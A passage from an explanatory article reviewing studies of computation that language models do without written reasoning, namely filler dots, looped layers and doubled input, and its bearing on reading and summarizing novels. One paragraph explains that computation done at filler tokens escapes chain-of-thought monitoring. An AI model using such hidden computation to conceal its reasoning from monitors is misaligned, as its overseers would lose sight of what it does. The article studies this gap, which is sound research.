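| Solve a chain of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Accuracy roughly doubled on the equations, the only one of the four tasks in which the prompt contains all the necessary information. In that respect it is the closest to reading, although the work is arithmetic. The chain is also short enough for a model to complete in one pass. The researchers examined DeepSeek-V3's internal states and found that the dots spread this single pass over more positions and did not imitate written steps.

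The model seems to do part of its computation at the dots. Brauer and colleagues took the results the model had stored at the dots for one question and inserted them while it was answering another. In the test with one recalled fact and 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Very long filler brought no further gain and eventually lowered accuracy.

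These results appear to contradict those of Leviathan and colleagues, who padded prompts with full stops and found no benefit. Both studies included DeepSeek-V3, but their tasks and instructions differed. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops as irrelevant, while Brauer and colleagues gave five examples that contained filler. It's unclear which difference matters most.

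Safety concerns motivated both studies of filler, because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought would miss computation it does while outputting dots. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values from the model's internal states, but only on tasks where they knew what kind of value to expect.

### Running the same layers again

Looped models add serial steps without adding any text. They send the output of a block of layers back through the same block before producing a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, four that it can repeat and two at the end, so r loops amount to 4r + 4 layers in sequence. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32. A user can therefore choose how many to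 run, and the number at which accuracy levels off depends on the task:

| Benchmark | Task | Loops before accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose how a short passage continues | About 8 |
| ARC Challenge, no examples in the prompt | Answer hard science questions | 8 to 12 |
| ARC Challenge, 1 example | The same | About 20 |
| ARC Challenge, 25 to 50 examples | The same | About 32 |
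| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems | More than HellaSwag |

Eight loops make 36 layers, as many as Qwen3-8B has. Layers in different models aren't equivalent, but this suggests that choosing a plausible continuation needs about as much depth as an ordinary model already has. Arithmetic benefits from more depth. The model solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop, and with 32 loops it solved 35% by the stricter of two scoring methods.

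The results for the science questions are more relevant to reading, because the model could use more loops when the prompt contained more examples, apparently to extract information from them. A long document might likewise benefit from more loops than a short passage, but this is only weak evidence because worked examples help a model in a different way than a story does.

Geiping and colleagues also argue that their model is better at reasoning about its context than at memorising facts. Its accuracy on a science quiz rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when they supplied a relevant fact with each question. But Pythia-12B, an older model without loops, gained more, from 35.4% to 48.0%, so the comparison doesn't show that looping makes a model better at using a text.

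Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested reading more directly. They trained small models that all run 20 layers per token but loop through some of them one, two, four or eight times. More loops mean fewer parameters for about the same computation. On five tasks where the answer depends on a passage, including SQuAD, the models with two or four loops did about as well as the unlooped model, but those with eight did worse. On questions about stored facts, the unlooped model was always best.

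The exponent φ measures the value of looping, where running a block r times is worth r^φ separate blocks. For reading, φ was 0.71, so four loops were worth about 2.7 blocks. For recalling stored facts, it was 0.58, so four loops were worth about 2.2 blocks. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real. If it is, reading depends less on having many separate parameters than recall does. The experiment held computation constant, so it doesn't show whether extra loops would improve a given model's reading.

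Other looped models suggest that there are limits to what repetition can add:

- In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), running six layers four times instead of once raised accuracy at looking up a variable's value from about 28% to 89%. When the value depended on another variable, accuracy rose only from about 20% to 23%.
- *SanSi* (2026) found no benefit from running more loops than a model had in training. A model trained with eight loops scored 72.0% after eight and 70.1% after sixteen. The extra loops also didn't help it follow longer chains of swapped objects, a task much like the hats.
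- *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) included two reading comprehension tests among nine benchmarks. Looping improved results on most of the nine, and a moderate number of loops worked best.

### What silent computation could do for a summary

The three methods would help with different parts of understanding a text. A second copy of a novel would let a model encode chapter three using the revelation in chapter twenty that the narrator is a liar. Dots could let it check many separate details at once. Loops could let it draw one conclusion from another without writing either down, if it had been trained to use them that way.

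In these experiments, only Jaaouine and King tested summaries, and they didn't measure whether the summaries were faithful. Most of the clear gains are on short puzzles and questions with one right answer. These gains show that extra computation can help without written reasoning, so a gain from thinking isn't enough to show that the content of the thinking mattered. Qwen3-8B wrote better character descriptions with an empty thinking space, but that result doesn't show whether the content mattered either, because the condition removed the reasoning without replacing it with other computation.

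A direct test would have one model summarize the same recent novels under four conditions: given the text once, given it twice, given it once followed by filler, and given it once with written reasoning before the summary. People would mark unsupported claims and missing points in summaries of equal length. If two copies worked as well as written reasoning, the main obstacle would probably be that the model first reads each chapter without knowing how the book ends. If only written reasoning helped, the model would seem to need to write down intermediate conclusions and read them back.
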